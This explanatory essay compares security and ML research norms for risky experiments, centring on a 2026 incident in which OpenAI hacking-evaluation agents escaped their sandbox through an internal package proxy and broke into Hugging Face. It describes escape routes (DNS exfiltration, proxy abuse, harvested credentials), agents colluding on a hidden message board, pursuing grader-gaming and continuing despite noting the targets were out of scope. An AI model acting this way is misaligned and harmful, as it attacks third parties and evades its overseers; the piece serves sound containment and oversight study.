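# How security engineering and machine learning research disagree about risky experiments

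## Two research communities and what each means by a risky experiment

People in computer security and machine learning (ML), two neighbouring fields of computer science, sometimes run experiments that could harm outsiders. People in the security community defend computer systems, attack them with permission, or study them on the assumption that someone hostile is trying to get in. The ML research community, in universities and companies, builds, trains and measures systems that learn from data, such as the language models behind chatbots. Each community has its own norms, the written and unwritten rules of conduct that members expect one another to follow, and these developed largely separately. The two sets of norms now overlap because some AI models can break into computers, and testing that ability is both ML research and a hacking exercise.

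### The Morris worm

Security research took some of its rules from one of its own experiments that went wrong. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, onto the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, Morris wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and stay hidden. To stop copies piling up, it checked whether a machine already had one. Morris feared that administrators would fake a "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway after one "yes" in seven. He badly underestimated how often the check would happen, and machines all over the country slowed down or crashed. He and a friend at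 Harvard eventually sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

Calling the worm an experiment is open to dispute. Spafford (2003) points out in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the worm's code contained nothing to halt its spread, and that Morris never explained himself in public. Spafford, a Purdue computer scientist who analysed the worm at the time, found it odd that so many colleagues felt sure it had been a harmless trial.

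Nobody counted the machines the worm infected. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, traces the usual figure of 6,000 to a guess. MIT estimated that 10% of its own machines were infected, and someone applied that share to the whole network, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable computers. A Harvard researcher who asked around online estimated 1,000 to 3,000, and Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000. Estimates of the cost, mostly in staff time, vary even more widely, from $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it do so.

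People who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the network, which protected them but also cut them off from the fixes that researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere were sending out. Six days after the release, a post-mortem meeting at the National Computer Security Center recommended a permanent crisis centre. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) dates the decision to 14 November, when the deputy director for research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Spafford instead credits a second break-in, on 29 November. Perhaps the second incident sped up a plan that already existed. DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 13 December, naming the recent "computer virus" as the kind of threat the team would respond to.

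CERT, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), began with five people and more than a hundred specialists on call. Its job was to coordinate the response to emergencies, collect information about flaws and fixes, and encourage precautions, but it had no authority to give orders. Two months later the Internet Activities Board, a technical group, declared it unethical to purposely seek unauthorized access or disrupt the network's intended use.

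These norms were not yet well established in 1988. Spafford recalls that some senior professionals may have started out by breaking into their own colleges' computers to show their skill, and that after the worm some people wanted Morris rewarded and the careless victims punished. The field was also slow to learn the lesson. Fifteen years later, Spafford complained that the same kinds of flaw were everywhere and that CERT/CC had played little part in responding to recent worms.

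### What each community takes for granted

Security engineers start by considering an opponent. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this habit to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy gets hold of its design. An opponent looks for the weakest point, so the average strength of the defences is a poor measure of security. Security engineers therefore write a threat model, which states who might attack, with what means, and what the system does not protect against.

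The security community applies the same suspicion to access. A well-built system refuses anything not expressly allowed, and the community holds its own members to a similar rule. In a penetration test, a client hires people to break into its systems and report how they did it. The testers need permission from someone entitled to give it (authorization), and a written list of the systems they may touch (the scope) and the methods they may use (the rules of engagement). Security people call hackers who work with permission "white hats" and criminals "black hats". A "grey hat" breaks in without permission but means well, which is roughly how Morris's defenders saw him.

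ML research measures systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes how shared benchmarks, such as ImageNet for recognising pictures and GLUE for language, let scattered groups concentrate on the same problem. Dehghani and colleagues note in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that averaging is the most common way to combine results. On a test of a thousand equally weighted items, one appalling answer lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point.

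Machine learning researchers have criticized their field's reliance on benchmark scores for years. *Position* (2026), which argues that ML should value ideas over leaderboard gains, points out that changing the random seed (the arbitrary starting number of a training run) can change a score by more than the reported improvement. These critics mostly worry that scores mislead. Benchmark culture has given researchers little reason to ask the separate question of whether taking the measurement could hurt somebody.

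The other habit of ML researchers is openness. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) counts sharing data and code as part of research integrity, because it lets others rerun the work. It also warns that unpublished negative results leave everyone too optimistic. Researchers therefore treat a failed run as data. They record it, change a setting and try again. This was sensible for a long time, since a program that mislabels photographs on a university server harms nobody. Ashurst and colleagues list effects on non-participants among the harms to consider, but they note that experiments which interact with people are relatively rare in ML. That history probably explains the difference between the fields better than carelessness among ML researchers does.

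Security engineering, like ML research, has a tradition of openness. Hall and colleagues describe how security researchers have argued for decades against hiding how systems work, and the field routinely publishes papers that demonstrate attacks. Security adds a convention about timing, in which researchers usually tell the maker of a flawed product before they tell the public.

ML researchers also have a fair complaint that worst-case thinking has no obvious stopping point. One can always imagine a cleverer attacker, whereas a benchmark gives two laboratories a number they can compare. Security engineers answer by tying the imagined attacker to evidence about real ones. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) finds AI work weak on this point. It cites criticism that researchers studying jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its training or filters are meant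 to prevent, pursue small gains in success rate without saying who would use the jailbreak or whether a web search would serve that person just as well.

Some people belong to both communities. Researchers in adversarial ML, the academic study of attacks on learning systems, publish in both fields. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, for example, presented their method for extracting training data from a language model at a security conference in 2021. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have teams that attack their own companies' AI. Sinha and several co-authors work at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT.

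They are still a minority. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 80 papers and found that security's ethical norms had not carried over well to NLP. It describes the two fields' ethics as having developed "in separate silos". *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues) examined why industry so seldom defends its models against attack. Its title suggests one reason, which is that some practitioners don't see security as their field.

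### Two meanings of red teaming

The confusion shows up in vocabulary too. "Red team" comes from Cold War military exercises in which red stood for the enemy. Security engineers borrowed it for exercises in which specialists imitate a real attacker and try to get into an organisation's building or network while a "blue team" defends it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background.

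Less than a year later, thousands of people queued at the hacker conference DEF CON to "red-team" eight language models. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how they typed prompts to try to get a model to assert a false sum or give up a made-up credit card number. A contestant could do well without breaking into anything, and CSET reports that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to red teaming in the security sense.

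Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI paper described exploiting an AI component, and no cyber paper did. The AI papers did not report the stage before an engagement, when a cyber team and its host agree on the scope and rules. Part of that gap has an innocent explanation, since someone who gets a chatbot to be rude from an ordinary account touches no one else's machine and may see little to negotiate.

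The term "red teaming" is also used in other ways. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, which seems to exclude a company's own red team. In *Organization Matters* (2025), practitioners' answers about what counts as red teaming varied with their employers and the systems they tested. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept it as a broad term but warn that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". A company that announces it has red-teamed a model may mean that specialists tried to steal the model, or that contractors spent a week trying to get it to produce insults.

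Sinha and colleagues think AI red teaming should become a branch of security red teaming. Their opponents reply that AI differs in kind from other software and that security's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing fast. Many AI flaws, for example, have no known fix, while a small code change often repairs an ordinary software flaw. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest way in, regardless of which department is responsible for it. That seems right where there is an attacker, but the argument is weaker for harms that don't involve one, such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely user's mental health.

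### When the thing under test can hack

Until recently the two communities could ignore each other with little harm. That changed with agents, AI models that take actions with tools, such as running commands or browsing the web. A capable agent can look for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break a system's security, and then use it. It might even find a zero-day, a vulnerability that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. The agent a researcher wants to study is therefore also a possible intruder. Sinha and colleagues remark that the software itself acts as the adversary here, and that the closest equivalent in traditional security is the insider threat, an employee who already has access.

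In an ordinary case, a company wants to know how well its new model can hack. It runs a capability evaluation, a test of what the model *can* do, often with the usual safeguards removed so that refusals do not hide its skill. The standard format is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human hackers also use for practice. The evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, on a target machine. They place the agent and the target in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running untrusted programs, and tell the agent to retrieve the flag. If there are 50 exercises with 20 attempts at each, the score is the share of the 1,000 attempts that end with the right text.

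An ML researcher would want to know, before starting:

- Did the exercises or their solutions appear in the training data?
- How much does the score vary from one attempt to the next?
- Would more time or better tools raise it, so that the test understates the model?
- How do skilled people do on the same exercises?
- Can another laboratory repeat the test?

A security engineer would ask different things:

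- What can the sandbox reach, including shared services that everyone has forgotten about?
- Who owns each of those machines, and did they agree to this?
- What will the agent try if an exercise is broken and has no solution?
- Are there real passwords anywhere inside?
- Who is watching, and how quickly can they stop it?
- If something gets out, whom do we call?

Both lists are reasonable, but they conflict. Removing safeguards, allowing more time and adding tools all make the measurement better and an accident more likely. If an agent retrieves the flag by a route the designers never planned, the ML researcher has to make an awkward decision about whether to count it, while the security engineer wants to know what else the agent could reach by that route.

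An experiment's average and worst case can be far apart. Suppose that on each attempt, the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of reaching a machine outside the sandbox. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%. An escape on one attempt could change the benchmark score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Assuming independence is generous, because a hole the agent finds on one attempt is still there on the next.

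An ML researcher can fairly object that the one in 10,000 figure is invented and that nobody will learn the true figure without running tests. The security engineer would agree, but would run the first tests as if the true figure were high.

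## Containment: how isolated a dangerous test must be

Running the first tests as if an escape were likely mostly means working on containment, the technical barriers that keep an experiment's effects inside its test environment. People often confuse containment with model safeguards and monitoring. Model safeguards act on what the model tries to do. Training makes the model refuse some requests, and separate programs called filters or classifiers block dangerous requests or answers. Monitoring means a person or program watches the test and can raise an alarm.

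Suppose an agent in a hacking exercise considers connecting to a stranger's server. If the safeguards work, the agent decides against it or a filter blocks the command. If the containment works, the agent tries but can't connect, because there is no network route to the server. With monitoring alone, the agent connects and somebody finds out afterwards, perhaps in time to limit the harm. Researchers often turn safeguards off for capability evaluations, so these evaluations depend on containment more than most other uses of a model do.

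### Air gaps and lesser barriers

The strictest barrier is an air gap, which means the system has no network connection to the outside world. Data can cross it only on a physical drive. An air gap can still fail, for instance when somebody carries an infected drive across. But there is no network software at the boundary for an intruder to attack, so the barrier's strength depends much less on the intruder's skill.

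Most test environments rely only on egress control, which restricts outbound traffic. A firewall refuses every outgoing connection except those on an approved list. The approved connections often run through a proxy, which fetches things from the internet on the test machines' behalf. Anything on the approved list is a possible way out. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, published by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a service that tracks attacks, warns that blocking the internet is not the same as having "no egress". Its example is the sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code, which blocked web traffic but allowed the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, used those lookups to send data out and commands in. They told OpenAI privately, and OpenAI deployed a fix in February 2026.

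Two further principles limit the damage when a barrier fails. Least privilege means giving each program and account only the access its job requires. Defence in depth means using several independent controls, so that one failure does not cause a breach. If an agent has a 1% chance of defeating each of two independent controls, it has a 0.01% chance of defeating both. But if both controls rely on the same server, an agent that takes over the server defeats both, and the chance of that is back to about 1%.

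Malware laboratories have run dangerous tests in isolation for decades. Analysts run malicious programs to see what they do, a practice called detonation. They use a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can wipe and restore in minutes, and keep real passwords and office systems off its network. Much malware stays inactive unless it can contact its operator, so analysts often set up fake internet services to answer it. When the fakes don't work, some laboratories allow a sample limited contact with the real internet over a separate line, so even security laboratories don't always isolate their tests completely. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends isolating AI tests like detonation environments, with no path to the open internet or to the credentials of live systems.

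### How OpenAI built its test environment

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI system. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had come out of an internal test. Much of what is public about that test comes from OpenAI's August technical report.

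OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block hacking in its products.

OpenAI had thought hard about the sandboxes in which the agents ran commands. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on the subject on 1 July. Bhardwaj explained that containers, a common way to keep programs apart, share the core of the host machine's operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose the whole machine. Bhardwaj preferred very small virtual machines, each with its own operating system core, and warned that models might try to take control of a system simply because they were overzealous in trying to help.

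The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but programming tasks often need packages, which are ready-made software that programmers download from public collections. OpenAI supplied them through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and kept copies, so the sandboxes never had to contact a public site. OpenAI says that this reduced outside access and made the system more reliable, and that it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

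That was a reasonable design for ordinary software, but it put one large, complicated program between all those sandboxes and the internet. Many of the sandboxes also shared a single Artifactory login, and Artifactory did not keep its users apart, so agents could use it to leave each other messages. On 12 May, two months before the break-in, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents had found a way to make Artifactory fetch web pages for them. In late June they gained administrator control of it, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the flaw it knew about and, despite earlier alerts, resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

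### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Agents regained internet access within about a day, again through Artifactory. On 9 July, one of them took control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect to the outside directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got around them by exploiting Artifactory, the one service it had permission to use.

According to the later account, the sandbox also failed, so The Stack's conclusion in July that the sandbox design was not the problem now looks too favorable. The Stack based that conclusion on OpenAI's first disclosures. The network block did stop direct connections, but this was of little use while a permitted service offered another route.

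Once outside, the agents first took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left accessible without a login, and used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their passwords while processing it, and other agents copied the method. By that afternoon the agents were running commands on those servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

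According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 July and 13 July, when it shut them out. The agents had far more access than they used. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that they opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark called CyberGym. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

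They did not stop there. By 19 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Schneier, a well-known security writer, asks how OpenAI's experiment differs from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". One difference is that Morris designed his program to spread, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay contained. The comparison is fair on containment, and it reflects somewhat poorly on OpenAI, which could have learned from the 38 years of experience since the worm.

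In July, the SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until somebody corroborated it. Hugging Face's logs have since corroborated the break-in, and outside investigators have examined what the agents were doing.

### What the agents were after

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of investigation at OpenAI's offices. The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They worked through more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' step-by-step reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model,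 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the attack, but joining was common among those that found the board. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went to Hugging Face largely for clues about how the benchmark's grader worked, in the hope of fooling it. Hugging Face had inferred that they came to steal the benchmark's solutions, but that was usually not their main aim. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, so they already had the answers. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route.

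The investigators classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The grader was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. ("Motive" here is shorthand for what the agents wrote while working.) OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the grader they were worried about did not exist. The agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

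Broken tasks seem to have started much of it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. Many of the unsolved tasks were impossible, though not necessarily all. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models never solved, so either the estimate is too high or some of the recorded successes were cheats.

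ML researchers are used to faulty benchmark items. A mislabelled photograph in an image recognition test slightly lowers every model's score, and a later edition can correct it. Here, some tasks were impossible to finish honestly, and an agent with a large budget kept looking for another way. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to turn up on the message board. Removing the impossible tasks would have improved the measurement and made the test safer, which makes it one of the few steps that belong on both fields' checklists.

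The findings about motive are less certain than the head count. The investigators had too much text to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose which dates and questions the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

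### The argument for an air gap

Rafe Pilling, director of threat intelligence at the security company Sophos's Counter Threat Unit, thinks OpenAI should have cut the test off from the internet altogether. The right environment for such a model, Pilling said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, is "completely air-gapped". The reasoning behind this view can be set out in four steps:

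1. To find out the most a model can do, testers have to remove the safeguards that make it do less.
2. Without safeguards, the test environment is the main barrier between the model and everybody else.
3. The testers don't yet know how good the model is at breaking out, because that ability is part of what they are measuring.
4. The environment therefore has to withstand an attacker stronger than any they have measured.

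The first step is too broad, because testers needn't start by assuming that every safeguard spoils the measurement. They have to remove filters that block hacking, since the test measures hacking, but they don't necessarily have to remove an instruction to leave other people's computers alone. After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation that counts how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software in place, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. If the same setup also makes agents give up sooner on legitimate attacks, the test would understate their ability, and testers would have to weigh that.

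Testers do know something in advance, which is a fair objection to the third step. They have results from earlier models, and they can raise the difficulty gradually. But an estimate made at the start of a test can still go out of date during it. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports the view of Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, that a long-running task can create new risks as it gains capabilities, and that each change calls for a fresh assessment. An agent that has picked up an administrator's password, or hundreds of collaborators, can do things that no test of a single agent would have revealed.

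Testing a sandbox beforehand is worth doing, but it shows only that the people who tried to get out failed. OpenAI had "tested and validated" this sandbox, yet the agents used flaws in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about.

The fourth step still leaves a choice of barriers. OpenAI itself concluded that no single control is fully reliable and that each needs independent ones behind it. Defence in depth of this kind, without an air gap, is probably enough for most tests. But a software barrier holds only if the model doesn't find a hole in it, and testers are least able to judge that risk when the model is new and unusually good at finding holes.

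### Packages, realism and cost

ML researchers can reply that a perfectly sealed test doesn't measure what a model could do in the real world. Programmers and hackers routinely download tools, so an agent that can't do so will fail tasks it could otherwise manage, and the company will then release a more dangerous model than it thinks it has. OpenAI's environment allowed packages because some tasks needed them. Real networks also contain odd machines and forgotten services that a tidy imitation leaves out.

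Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that access to a proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for obtaining packages. He said the agents should have asked human operators or other agents outside the sandbox to put the packages in a place that the sandboxed agents could read but not change.

Human approval would be slow with tens of thousands of agents. Keirstead suggests using other agents, but they might be persuaded to approve requests they should refuse. It seems simpler to copy a large collection of packages into the test environment before the test begins. ExploitGym's tasks are fixed, so its users can predict most of what an agent will need and add anything missing before the next run. A read-only copy with no outside connection would have removed the agents' route to the internet. It would also have removed this message board, because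 the agents could not have written to the copy.

Realistic networks are hard to copy, but malware analysts show that fakes can be good enough for many purposes. Hacking exercises already use fake companies with fake staff and documents. Some questions can't be answered this way, such as how many real companies an agent could break into in a week, because a laboratory can't reproduce the whole internet. An experiment on real companies would need their consent, however good its sandbox was.

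A literal air gap would have to surround both the model and its sandbox, along with everything that connects them. The sandbox only carries out commands. The model runs on other computers and must receive the result of each command before it can choose the next, so testers can't put an air gap between the two.

Keirstead also said that data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, are standard in high-security tests. A diode between the model and the sandbox has the same limitation, but one at the outer edge could let packages in and nothing out. Staff would then have to take the results out by hand or through another tightly controlled channel.

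A company would have to set aside expensive computers for its dangerous tests and give up the convenience of a shared cluster. That would be wasteful for routine evaluations, but it seems justified when the company is testing its most capable hacking model with the filters off. OpenAI has since made part of this change by barring high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly.

### Whether the walls or the model failed

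Many security people saw little new in the incident. SANS Internet Storm Center called the escape a "classic containment failure". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy" with its evaluations. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, believed that a freely downloadable model from 2025, given suitable hacking software, could carry out this kind of sandbox escape and break into most networks. He said this was "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes."

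Ptacek's remark appeared on 22 July, before the detailed reports. According to those reports, the agents found several previously unknown flaws, both in Artifactory and at Hugging Face, and combined them over days, which goes beyond breaking into a careless network. After reading Hugging Face's timeline, Willison concluded that the best models, without guardrails, will find an exploit if one exists. Nobody has published a rerun of the test with a 2025 model, so Ptacek may still be right. That would hardly help OpenAI, because its sandbox would have failed against an attacker whose abilities were already known.

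Security firms' own agents have also escaped tests. In August 2026, Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reported accounts from the founders of two firms that build hacking agents for defenders. One was Horizon3.ai co-founder Anthony Pillitiere, who was running an early version of the firm's agent on his home network in 2019, well before ChatGPT. The agent found the control page of a sound card, searched the web for the default password and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it out of his network, and it began scanning other systems.

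At Armadin, an agent in a basic capture-the-flag exercise tried to break out of the exercise's virtual machine because it reasoned that the flag might be reachable on the host system. A similar incident happened at OpenAI on a much larger scale.

Both accounts come from people with something to sell, and neither gives enough detail for an outsider to check. Still, the founders had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing incident. Snehal Antani, Horizon3.ai's chief executive, told Axios that the AI companies' "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll" among practitioners. This criticism is somewhat hypocritical, since his own firm's agent got out through a misconfigured firewall in a founder's house. The 2019 incident shows that people who know the rules of containment can still fail to apply them.

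Armadin, a security firm, responded to the escape by changing how its agents behaved, rather than relying only on stronger isolation. Evan Peña, its chief offensive security officer, said the firm had to learn to give its agents guardrails, rules of engagement and context, and to stop them from constantly hunting for flags.

People who work on alignment, the effort to make models act as their makers intend, would say the serious failure came when the agents attacked a stranger's computers, and that it would have been just as serious if the attack had failed. A sandbox that blocks such attacks may even hide the problem. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, explains in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their makers train them not to.

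The transcripts support this view. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and then carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded agents for succeeding by unintended routes, and that they probed the surrounding systems more as training went on.

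OpenAI had removed filters and left out the instructions and checks it uses in its products, but that doesn't fully explain the agents' bad conduct. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, neither model was "helpful-only", meaning trained to comply with any request. The models still had whatever training they had received in respecting limits, and for most of the agents on the board it wasn't enough. Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a "major warning shot" in a personal account, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

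*When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by Ross McKerchar of Sophos, comes closest to reconciling the two positions. It presents the OpenAI case as mainly a story about containment, along with Anthropic's evaluation incidents, in which misconfigured test environments gave Claude models internet access. But McKerchar accepts that guardrails in the model can provide defence in depth, behind controls that don't depend on the model's judgement.

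That order of priority makes sense in a laboratory. Testers running a new model for the first time don't know how it will behave, but they can check beforehand whether any network connection leads out of the building. The order makes less sense once the model is on sale, because customers connect agents to their email, their code and the open internet to make them useful, without a developer's sandbox in between.

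## Monitoring a test, stopping it and telling those harmed

Security teams handle a break-in with a routine called incident response. They detect the problem, isolate the affected machines, preserve evidence, notify the people affected and afterwards review what happened. A responder who finds an unknown program on a server usually cuts the server off before working out what the program does. Sometimes, though, responders quietly watch intruders for a while to find every machine under their control.

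Hugging Face followed most of this routine in July 2026. Its staff fixed the flaws the agents had used, removed the agents from its systems, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced stolen credentials. The company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It published its notice on 16 July, three days after shutting the agents out, while still checking whether they had reached any customer data.

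ML researchers usually let a run finish and read the transcripts later. This is convenient, and it also avoids losing data selectively. If researchers halt every agent that does something alarming, they lose the runs from which they would learn the most about what the model can do.

The volume of text is another obstacle. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures, who told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. The models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

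### Telling a victim and telling a maker

The duty to report an incident is easy to confuse with the duty to disclose a flaw. Reporting an incident means telling victims that someone got into their systems and what the intruder took, so that they can change passwords and check for damage. Disclosing a flaw means telling a product's maker about a weakness so that the maker can fix it for every customer. A researcher can disclose a flaw that has never hurt anyone, while victims need to hear quickly even if no product was at fault, such as when the intruder used a leaked password.

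On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory, the package service on its own network, and the next day it told the maker, JFrog, about the flaw they had used. On 26 May, according to OpenAI, agents had also found six Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed online and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July break-in, but the tokens' owners would still have wanted to know. By its own account, OpenAI did not tell Hugging Face about its agents until 20 July. Staff may not have noticed the tokens in May, which would excuse OpenAI for not reporting them then, but not for failing to monitor the agents.

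Companies other than Hugging Face were also entitled to be notified. In a 28 July update to its public notice, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It was still notifying the owners of those services.

### OpenAI's decisions from May to July

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. Training continued, and the leaders who handled the next emergency did not learn how significant these observations were.

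On 27 June a security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many of the numbered channels on a network's machines to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they kept it for another week.

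On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed Artifactory, responders found the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, preserved its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials, all of which is standard incident response. A rebuilt Artifactory was running within about six hours. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet that night.

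The restart is harder to defend than the response on 5 July. The leaders in charge did not understand that agents had been coordinating through the service, although colleagues had seen this in May and again eight days earlier. They therefore treated the takeover as a fault in Artifactory, even though the agents were likely to look for another fault.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face published its notice, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

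At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI finally exposed them. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage and created a new administrator account. One agent also solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that on that day a different internal model, in a separate test, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator. This should bother ML researchers as much as security engineers, because an intrusion that nobody cleans up changes the conditions of every later run. The runs are then no longer independent, and their scores are hard to interpret.

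On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because an intruder had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the intruder was its own agents (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced this the next day.

OpenAI told people quickly once it knew, but it took nine days to find out that its agents had been running commands on another company's servers. All three of its alerts came on a weekend (27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays). That may be chance, but it means the decisions probably fell to whoever was on call, without the researchers who knew the experiment there to help.

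The monitoring raised alarms, and people read them but let the evaluations continue or restart. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI underestimated the monitoring when he told The Stack in July that there seemed to have been none in the environment apart from recordings of the models' output.

OpenAI had monitoring programs that read its models' step-by-step reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the test is biased in their favor. The security team also might not have acted on the alert, given what happened on 27 June.

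### Earlier warnings

OpenAI may have had warnings before May. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* says the Financial Times spoke to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, some of whom said OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", because models in earlier tests had escaped their environments and attempted real-world damage. The Decoder reports that an anonymous employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that OpenAI always tried to patch the holes.

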